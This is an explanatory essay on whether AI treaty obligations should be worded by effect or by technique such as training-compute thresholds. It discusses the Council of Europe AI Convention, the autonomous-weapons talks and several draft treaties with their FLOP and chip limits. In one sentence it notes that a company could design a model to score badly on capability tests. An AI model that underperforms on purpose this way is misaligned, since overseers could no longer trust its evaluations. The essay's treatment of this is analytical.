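# Technology-neutral and technology-specific wording in AI treaty obligations

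## What treaty drafters have to choose

Drafters of an international treaty on artificial intelligence have to define what it controls, and they can do this in two ways. Technology-neutral wording defines an obligation by an effect, a function or a risk without specifying the technique, as in a duty to prevent AI systems from causing mass deaths. Technology-specific wording names a particular thing, such as a type of chip, a kind of model or a quantity of computation.

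Legislators faced the choice between technology-neutral and technology-specific wording long before AI, in laws on telephone networks, electronic signatures and personal data. The choice is harder in a treaty because AI techniques change within months, whereas states may need years to agree on a text and more years to amend it. There is also often no court with the power to settle what an unclear clause covers. Neutral wording should still apply when techniques change, but parties can argue at length over what it covers. A numerical threshold gives inspectors something to measure, but it may be at the wrong level after a few years.

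### The parts of an obligation

Almost any treaty obligation has four parts. The scope sets which things or activities the treaty covers. The trigger is the condition that makes a particular duty apply to something within that scope. The third part is the duty itself, and the fourth is the means of checking, by which other parties find out whether a state has complied. Drafters choose between neutral and specific wording separately for each part, as these invented phrases show.

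| Part | Neutral wording | Specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs" | "large language models" |
| Trigger | "where the system poses a serious risk of mass harm" | "where training used more than a stated amount of computation" |
| Duty | "reduce the risk to an acceptable level" | "keep the model on machines with no internet connection" |
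| Means of checking | "inspectors may use any method suited to the facts in dispute" | "inspectors shall count the chips of the types on the list" |

A treaty can use neutral wording for some provisions and specific wording for others. It could forbid dangerous systems in neutral terms and still send inspectors to count chips. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, already mixes the two. It defines an AI system by its autonomy and its capacity to infer outputs from inputs, whatever the method. But its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, start at a set amount of training computation. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, call that threshold a significant shift away from neutrality. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that Amazon and Microsoft,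 among others, supported or advised.

Regulators have older names for the two ways to word the duty. A performance standard states the required result, such as a maximum level of radio interference, and a design standard prescribes the component or method. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that a firm knows exactly what to do under a design standard, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard. On balance they still prefer performance standards, with an exception that matters for AI: a performance standard may be unsuitable where regulators have trouble verifying compliance and the possible harm is great, as with nuclear power plants.

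### One duty, drafted three ways

AI proposals with technology-specific wording commonly limit training compute. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model examples, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic involved, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in the run, not the number performed per second.

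For language models, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

With a fifth more parameters and the same text, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25, which is above 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 operations a second take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations.

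The rule uses training compute as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability. The proxy works only to the extent that more compute goes together with more capability.

Suppose, then, that states want to stop the development of AI that could cause mass harm. A neutral draft, the risk ban, might read:

> No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk of mass harm.

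A specific draft, the compute ban, might read:

> No Party shall carry out, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to carry out, a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP.

The annex version keeps the risk ban as the main article and puts the figure in a technical annex, a part of the treaty that the parties can change more easily than the rest:

> The Parties shall presume that a system poses an unacceptable risk if its training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, unless the Party concerned shows otherwise.

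Two hypothetical models illustrate the differences. The first is small, trained with only 10^24 FLOP, but it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The compute ban does not cover it. The risk ban does, if the other parties can establish the danger and agree that it is unacceptable. The annex version also prohibits it, but the presumption does not apply below the annex's compute threshold, so the accusing state has to prove the whole case.

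The other model forecasts the weather and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The compute ban prohibits it even if it is harmless, while the risk ban permits it. Under the annex version, its developer's government would have to show that the model threatens nobody, which it could presumably do.

The drafts therefore differ in who has to prove what, as well as in what they forbid. Under the compute ban, the parties can dispute only how much compute was used. Under the risk ban, they dispute whether a system is dangerous, and the complaining state has to prove that it is. The annex version uses the compute figure to decide which side has the burden of proof. Its drafters must also decide whether systems below the figure should be presumed safe. The wording above does not include that presumption. If it did, the small pathogen model would be presumed safe, and much of the compute ban's blind spot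 would return.

### Neutral is not the same as vague

Critics of neutral wording are often objecting to its vagueness, which is a separate problem. Neutral wording refers to a result, while specific wording refers to a technique. Both kinds occur in vague and precise forms, depending on how clearly the wording separates one case from another.

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people" | a score of 205 on a capability index |
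| Specific | "frontier model" | a training run above 10^25 FLOP |

OpenAI's principle of "evolving limits" is neutral but vague, since it mentions no technique and sets no definite limit. It comes from *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 on superintelligence. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the phrase and reads it as a fancy way of having no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does point to a yardstick. Downes notes that the company refers to perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. A limit expressed in perplexity would be far more precise, but it would fit only systems that work by that kind of prediction, so the wording would be more technology-specific.

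A capability score avoids that step. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. A model of any design could set off this trigger, and anyone with the test results could tell whether it had. The duty is technology-specific because it is a share of compute, so this is another case of a neutral trigger paired with a specific duty. The proposal is for company commitments, and a treaty that borrowed the idea would depend on an index that a private organisation maintains and may revise.

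The term "frontier model" refers to a kind of model, but the frontier moves with every release, and the term doesn't specify how far behind the most advanced model another can fall and still count.

The two distinctions are connected in practice. Things that inspectors can count tend to be technical, so drafters who want precision tend to choose technology-specific wording. But if the risk ban is too vague, the natural first remedy is to add a list of harms or a test that a system must not pass. Vagueness is a reason to name compute in the treaty only if those remedies fail.

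### Three meanings of neutrality

Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who recommend "technological neutrality" for information technology law use the phrase in "a number of divergent senses". Meyers and colleagues distinguish three senses.

One meaning of technology neutrality is equal treatment, where the law treats technologies that do the same job in the same way and lets firms choose how to reach a required result. Another is that laws should last. Legislatures cannot reopen a statute every six months, a period Meyers and colleagues describe as an eternity in AI development, so the text has to withstand technical change. The third is that the state should not pick winners. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) found this principle in European telecoms law and took it to mean that the market should decide which technologies succeed. Maxwell and Bourreau divide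 the meanings differently, treating the result-based standard as a separate meaning and not listing durability separately.

Of the meanings of technology neutrality, durability matters most for a treaty on dangerous AI. Equal treatment and restraint mainly protect competition between firms, which is not why states would negotiate a ban on mass-harm systems. Equal treatment still has some relevance, because a compute ban restricts a country whose developers rely on very large training runs more than one whose developers manage with small ones. Durability matters even more in a treaty than in domestic law, because a parliament can correct its own statute by majority vote, while an amendment to a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it.

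Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, gave the most useful version of this meaning, which is that legislation should be abstract enough to last as technologies change but still provide sufficient legal certainty. These aims compete, and for Koops the balance depends on factors such as how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. AI is about as turbulent as any technology, which favours abstraction, but a government that suspects a rival of a secret training run wants certainty at once. Koops suggests, among other things, legislating at several levels and mixing abstract and concrete rules under periodic review, which is close to the annex version.

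Neutral wording is only one means to durability, and *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation* (2025), an article on the AI Act, warns against treating the two as synonyms. One reason, from Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, is that a law that names no technology may still be written with a particular one in mind, which shows only when something new arrives. The risk ban can be criticized on this ground because it refers to "an AI system", as though the danger would come from one identifiable product. It would fit badly if the harm came from thousands of separate programs, each harmless alone. Hildebrandt (2013) goes further and argues that technology-neutral law can require technology-specific law to compensate, because technology is never neutral in its effects.

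### Where the choice arises in late 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law already uses technology-neutral wording. It takes a risk-based approach to AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind and lists 21 signatories as of June 2026.

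The Convention contains no compute figure and is not yet in force. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only one, by the European Union, which is not a member state. When it ratified, the EU committed in a declaration to apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act. A technology-neutral treaty would therefore apply to developers in Europe through a law that contains a compute figure of 10^25 FLOP.

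Legislation already uses compute thresholds to set obligations for companies, and research groups have written such thresholds into complete draft treaties. Other proposals have not yet settled on neutral or specific wording. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". This wording is technology-neutral but leaves the level open, and a negotiator could define it by describing dangerous abilities or by setting a number of FLOP.

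## The case for technology-neutral obligations

Supporters of technology-neutral obligations think nobody negotiating today can name the techniques that will matter in ten years, and they observe that governments seldom reopen a treaty once they have agreed on it. A treaty that names present techniques would then, for much of the time it is in force, apply to techniques that developers have stopped using. Banning a technique can also speed up this change, because it gives developers a reason to work on alternatives.

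The history of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention gives the forecast some support. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study, traces the treaty to September 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a committee to advise on a legal framework. The study draws on interviews about the negotiations. The committee published its list of possible elements in December 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later, and the negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023. If drafters had listed the important techniques in 2021, they would probably have said little about general-purpose chatbots. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A week later OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer before replying, which loosened the link between training compute and capability.

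Naval arms control offers a precedent for the argument from incentives. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped five powers' total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the powers then competed in building cruisers of about the maximum size until Britain, Japan and the United States agreed on cruiser limits in 1930. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would similarly give developers reason to get more out of smaller runs, for instance by training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

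The comparison is loose. Computation is expensive, so developers would look for ways to use less of it even without a ban, and a treaty would only add to that incentive. Neutral wording can also shift developers' effort. If a state breaks the treaty only when its system is dangerous, its developers benefit from making the danger hard to show.

### How the Framework Convention avoids naming techniques

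The Council of Europe describes the Framework Convention as "essentially technology-neutral" and says this is meant to help it last. The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not mention neural networks, training or size. The drafters took it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that had revised its definition in November 2023.

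The drafters gave their reasons for the definition in an explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published to aid understanding and not as an authoritative interpretation. They wanted to harmonise terms between countries. They also wanted the definition to provide legal certainty while being abstract enough to stay valid as technology changes, two aims that Koops thought lawmakers must trade off. Parties may make the definition more precise in their own law, provided they do not narrow it.

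The Convention's definition is neutral between methods of inference, but it covers only systems that infer. The drafters meant to leave out software that just carries out rules written by people. Suppose one welfare office flags possible fraud with a program that learned from past cases, and another uses a points table that officials wrote by hand. Both may wrongly flag the same applicants, and human rights law applies to both, but only the first office has an AI system in the Convention's sense. This is probably a small loss for a treaty on mass harm, since nobody expects software that follows hand-written rules to design a pathogen.

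The definition excludes so little that an ordinary spam filter meets it. Article 3 limits the treaty's scope to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A system that could cause mass deaths would meet that condition because it threatens the right to life.

The drafters also came to describe what people do with AI systems more abstractly. The opening article of Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) lists design, development, use and decommissioning. The corresponding article of the final treaty refers to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". The drafters explain in the Council of Europe's report that they wanted to include everything from design to retirement, whoever does it, so that the treaty would cover future risks as well as present ones. They left out a list of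 activities because these may depend on the type of technology and change over time. The report gives eight examples, including data collection, testing and the fine-tuning of existing models, but only as illustrations. The drafters add that the word "within" should have no limiting effect.

If a treaty attaches its duties to training, the parties will have to decide whether improving a finished model by connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer counts as training. The lifecycle wording avoids this question because it already covers operation.

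The central duty is just as open, requiring each Party to adopt or maintain appropriate measures, "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is. The treaty gives no formula for combining severity with probability and sets no level of risk at which a particular measure becomes compulsory. According to the explanatory report, a government should first assess the risks in a given context and then decide whether its existing law is enough. It may respond with legislation, an agreement with industry, guidance or court decisions. It may also use what the drafters call horizontal measures, such as discrimination or data protection law, which apply whatever the technology.

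If a small model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one government could require a licence for such models because the harm would be severe, while another could issue a guidance note because it thinks the harm very improbable. Both could claim to comply, because the drafters left each Party to balance the competing interests for itself. This obligation is much weaker than the risk ban, under which states would at least be arguing about the same limit.

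The 21 signatories listed by Overheid.nl include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. As of early December 2026, only the EU has ratified the Convention, and four more ratifications are needed for it to enter into force. No one has therefore had to apply its wording as binding treaty law during two years of rapid technical change. Hoxtell instead bases the claim that technology-neutral wording can last on the older Convention on Cybercrime, relying on an account by Hanne Juncher, a director at the Council of Europe, which produced both treaties.

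### Faults of neutral wording and faults of the bargain

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law helped draft the Convention alongside other civil society groups. When it opened for signature, Fanucci told Reuters that its principles were overbroad and full of caveats. Fanucci doubted that they offered legal certainty or could be enforced effectively, and objected to the exemption for national security and the lighter treatment of companies. Commentators in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement mechanisms.

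Hoxtell concludes that the treaty's neutral, principle-based wording should let it cover new developments without amendment, but that its exemptions will probably limit what it achieves.

Neutrality is not to blame for the caveats, because the drafters could have removed them without naming a technology. Under Article 15, each Party "shall seek to ensure" that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, "as appropriate for the context". Without those two phrases, the article would be a clear, firm duty that still applied to any kind of AI. Article 16 requires each Party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. A firmer text could require the ban itself and still be neutral. The negotiators left that decision to governments, and a treaty that specified compute figures could also do so.

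Overbreadth is a harder case. Article 7 requires measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI. The reference to dignity is vague, so what a government must do to comply is unclear. Replacing "artificial intelligence systems" with "large language models" would not make it clearer. A list of forbidden practices would help, and drafters could define those practices by their effects, without naming a technology.

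In the Council of Europe's report, the drafters explain that they chose general principles so that the principles would apply flexibly in rapidly changing contexts. The interviews behind Hoxtell's study suggest another motive. Many EU governments and the European Commission preferred a treaty that many countries would join to a more ambitious one with few members. They could accept a less ambitious treaty because the AI Act already bound them to stricter rules. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the UK, also wanted flexibility. General wording both made the treaty more durable and helped attract members, so it's hard to say how much vagueness the negotiators would have accepted for durability alone.

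The origins of the exemptions are clearer. The European Commission wanted the treaty to apply to private companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and they largely prevailed. For all other companies, a Party must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the Convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. According to the declarations on Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has opted for other measures.

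The roles were reversed on national security, with US officials arguing for including it, partly because they thought the obligation would keep out governments that disrespect human rights. The Commission had no mandate to agree from EU member states, which had also insisted on keeping national security outside the AI Act. The exemption for national defence comes instead from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

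Governments also resisted detailed rules on research because they feared stifling innovation. The Convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most serious gap for dangerous AI. If a company trained a very capable model and let only its own staff use it, it's not obvious whether the model would count as available for use.

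Neutral wording does not require any of these exemptions. States could also ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP "except for purposes of national security". But neutral wording may indirectly make exemptions more likely. A definition that covers almost every AI system affects police databases, university laboratories and intelligence services at once, and each has a ministry to defend it. A treaty limited to a few very large training runs would affect fewer ministries. This could explain part of the resistance over research, but it explains the dispute over national security less well, because EU governments wanted to keep their security services out of any common AI rules, however narrow.

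### Autonomous weapons and the review conference of November 2026

Military rivals are among the governments negotiating the wording on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The protocols contain both technology-neutral and technology-specific wording. Protocol I forbids any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, whatever the fragments are made of. Protocol IV forbids laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so it would not cover a device that blinded soldiers by other means.

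The rolling text, a draft that experts are preparing on autonomous weapons, describes these weapons by function. In its 2025 versions, a lethal autonomous weapon system is roughly a combination of weapons and other components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The description does not require AI, so it could cover a system that uses a targeting method not yet invented.

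Some old equipment also meets it. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without further human action. Few governments want to give up such defences, so the duties and exceptions in the rest of the text have to separate them from the weapons that cause concern. The meaning of "intervention" is also open to argument. A soldier who approves each target intervenes, but it is less clear whether a soldier who switches the system on and limits it to a certain area for an hour does.

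*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva for a review conference in the week of 16 November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last days. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone an hour and a half later. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

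The expert group will continue working on the document until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The parties left it to the group to recommend whether the document should have legal force.

Løvold supports a treaty and has no sympathy for the Russian position, but the sequence of drafts is informative regardless. The parties fought over whether the result would bind them and whether it would prohibit anything. In this account, the definition of an autonomous weapon did not stop them. A functional description had spared the experts from listing techniques, but it did not win over states that opposed binding rules. A description by technique would presumably have met the same opposition.

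### Rules, standards and the number of training runs

Supporters of neutral wording can also appeal to the economics of lawmaking. The classic analysis is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of its content for a court to decide afterwards.

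Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out in advance what the law should allow. Standards cost more to apply. Drivers or their lawyers have to predict what a court will think excessive, and the court then has to decide. Lawmakers pay the cost of writing a rule once, while the cost of applying a standard returns with every case. In simplified form, let *R* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the extra cost of each application of the standard, and *n* the number of applications. The rule is cheaper overall when

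*n* × *s* > *R*.

So rules pay for common conduct such as driving, and standards for conduct that is rare or differs greatly from case to case.

Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is closer to the difference between precise and vague wording than to the difference between technology-specific and technology-neutral wording. A limit of 205 points on a capability index names no technique, but it is a rule because anyone can know the limit before acting. His analysis therefore supports neutral wording only where that wording is vague, as in the risk ban's phrase "unacceptable risk of mass harm".

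The frequency argument seems at first to support the risk ban. Few organisations can afford many runs of 10^25 FLOP, and developers on that scale can pay for expert advice on what a standard requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreeing on a compute limit and a method of counting would cost the parties $60 million more than agreeing on the words "unacceptable risk", and that judging a run under the risk ban costs $3 million more than checking it against the limit. The limit would then break even only at 20 runs. With ten runs, the risk ban would add $30 million in judging costs, half the extra cost of agreeing on the limit.

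However, the calculation assumes that only large runs need judging. The risk ban also covers small models, including the pathogen model, so somebody has to examine enough of them to find the dangerous ones. If the parties examine 100 small models at the same price, they spend another $300 million and the saving disappears. The rarity of large training runs is an argument for a standard that applies only to large runs, and the drafters would need a compute figure to define which runs are large.

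Opponents also reply that Kaplow's analysis presupposes a court that can apply the standard with binding effect. Each judgment also clarifies the standard for later cases, so an open standard can gradually become almost as predictable as a rule. States have no such court by default, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. Two rivals that each interpret "unacceptable risk" for themselves may spend years disputing one training run and set no precedent for the next. If each dispute costs $15 million instead of $3 million, disputes over ten runs cost $150 million, and the compute limit is much cheaper. Never resolving the dispute may do more harm than the expense.

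This reply is strong for a treaty between the United States and China, but distrust also makes rules harder to agree on. Governments that took most of a night to agree to change "negotiate" to "elaborate" would not settle a compute limit quickly, especially because any figure would suit some countries' developers better than others'. Some groups of states also do have courts. A national judge could use the Framework Convention's principles when applying domestic law, and Hoxtell expects that the European Court of Human Rights could draw on them indirectly in interpreting existing rights. That court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan. The Convention's own body, the Conference of the Parties, can recommend an interpretation and help with the friendly settlement of disputes, but cannot impose a ruling.

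States can also create a tribunal in the treaty itself. Members of the World Trade Organization did so, and for more than twenty years its Appellate Body ruled on open questions such as whether a trade restriction was "necessary" to protect health. In December 2019 it lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Drafters who rely on an open standard for AI would have to make sure no single government could disable the tribunal by blocking appointments.

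## The case for technology-specific obligations

The main reason to put a number in a treaty is that it leaves less to interpret, which helps when states have no tribunal they trust to decide what "unacceptable risk" means. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. Had they banned "excessively powerful" tests instead, they could have argued over each one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this cap as a precedent for the figures in its own draft treaty, and says such caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language.

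In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations of the 150-kiloton cap, and seismologists disagreed about how to calculate an explosion's yield from the tremor. Better measurements could narrow this dispute because it was about a fact, but they could not settle whether a test was "excessively powerful".

A compute threshold can also apply before anyone is harmed. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, calculate the training compute in advance from the model's planned size and the amount of data. Under the risk ban, the best evidence that a model is dangerous may not be available until the model has been trained.

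A threshold also makes it clear to most people that the treaty doesn't concern them. The Framework Convention's definition of an AI system includes a spam filter, so somebody has to consider whether the filter could interfere with human rights. A compute threshold excludes the filter immediately. According to Scher and colleagues, only 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments may more readily accept intrusive duties that apply to so few projects.

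Finally, it is easy to notice when a numerical threshold needs revision, because a model far below it turns out to be dangerous or many models above it turn out to be harmless. Problems with a phrase like "unacceptable risk" are harder to notice, because governments can change what they mean by it without changing the text.

### Why training compute

A treaty could instead set thresholds by parameter count, number of users or test scores. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives six reasons to prefer training compute. The most important is that training compute roughly tracks risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue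 the wrong aims.

The other five reasons are practical. Compute is a single quantity that is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training starts. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Finally, training cost rises with compute, so a threshold can spare small organisations. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

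Each of the alternatives lacks some of these advantages. Developers can remove parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. Test scores are closer to what a treaty is about, but they are available only after some training, and small changes in a question's wording can alter them. A company could also design a model to score badly. "Effective compute", which adjusts the count for improvements in algorithms, has no agreed measurement method.

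Heim and Koessler are frank about the weakness of compute as a proxy. It correlates with loss, loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each was 0.8 and that nothing else connected compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk.

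They therefore want compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. They would let compute alone determine the safeguards only if the threshold were so high that it affected just a few rich organisations. Their paper thus supports a compute trigger for reporting and testing duties, but it gives little support to the compute ban, which would forbid the harmless weather model however well it did in tests.

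### The thresholds in one draft treaty

Defenders of an outright ban need a further argument, which Scher and colleagues supply. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and they point out that nobody knows how much training it would take to create. If a model might be catastrophic as soon as it exists, testing it after training is too late, so they set the ban's threshold below the amount of training at which they expect danger.

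Their draft, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. It contains four linked figures.

| What the draft measures | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| A training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site |
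| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared facility under monitoring |

The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a lower limit because developers have already published the parameters of many powerful models. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop people from improving them much.

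Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the original training, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. But they also report that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, which favours the draft's separate limit on post-training. The 1% figure also predates o1-preview and later reasoning models, for which post-training is a larger part of the work.

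The draft's compute ban does not cover the hypothetical pathogen model, because its training run of 10^24 FLOP is not above the ban's threshold. The run does exceed the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would need the inspectors' approval, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. A lighter duty with a low threshold can therefore apply to some models that the ban does not cover.

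The draft also specifies how to count operations. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an H100 completes about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot reduce the total by switching number formats.

The cluster limit supports the training limits, as some arithmetic shows. One H100 can perform 989 teraFLOP, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations, per second in the 16-bit format. Sixteen of them can perform

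16 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time that sixteen chips would need at full use:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

In practice, chips never run at full capacity. Scher and colleagues assume that they run at half capacity but use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, so their estimated times are the same. With 16-bit arithmetic at half capacity, the sixteen chips would need about four years in the first case and two weeks in the second.

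The largest cluster that may go undeclared could reach the reporting threshold in about a week, but a banned run on it would take so long that few people would attempt it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full capacity would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of large clusters.

The calculation also shows that the owner of an undeclared cluster could break the post-training ban, because sixteen H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit for clusters. That would double the time to about 146 days, but a patient violator could still wait that long.

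### A chip as a unit and a chip as a boundary

Naming the H100 in a treaty would be a mistake if the draft simply said that nobody may keep more than sixteen H100s outside a declared facility. Chipmakers replace their products every few years, and the rule would not cover a faster chip that Nvidia sold under another name.

The draft instead uses the H100 as a unit of measure. One H100-equivalent is a computing speed of 989 teraFLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two, whoever makes it. Scher and colleagues list 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among their examples of covered clusters.

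Even a unit depends on assumptions about technology. This one treats operations per second as a chip's most important property. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters too and add a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of sixteen H100s. A future processor that trained models well with few operations and little memory would still count for less than it should. The unit also stays the same as computing gets cheaper. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but if the price of that much computing falls far enough, hobbyists will begin to exceed the limit.

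Elsewhere the draft does use a technique as a boundary. It defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a manufacturing process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, and it treats AI chips as a subset of these. A chip made with an older process is therefore not an AI chip under the draft, even if it trains models well. This matters little while older processes produce slow chips, but a new design could make the boundary obsolete.

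Small changes can make technology-specific wording last longer. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to refer to "operations" rather than floating-point operations, because developers might later train models mainly with integer arithmetic. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, avoided the problem by covering "integer or floating-point operations".

### How far apart the proposals are

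*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four deal mainly with verification and set no compute threshold. The other four, all from 2025, do set thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table below converts their limits on computing speed into H100 equivalents.

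| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Licence or monitoring for computing faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s |

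Across the four proposals, the highest compute threshold for banning a training run is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited that run, but the run is below every training threshold in the other three proposals.

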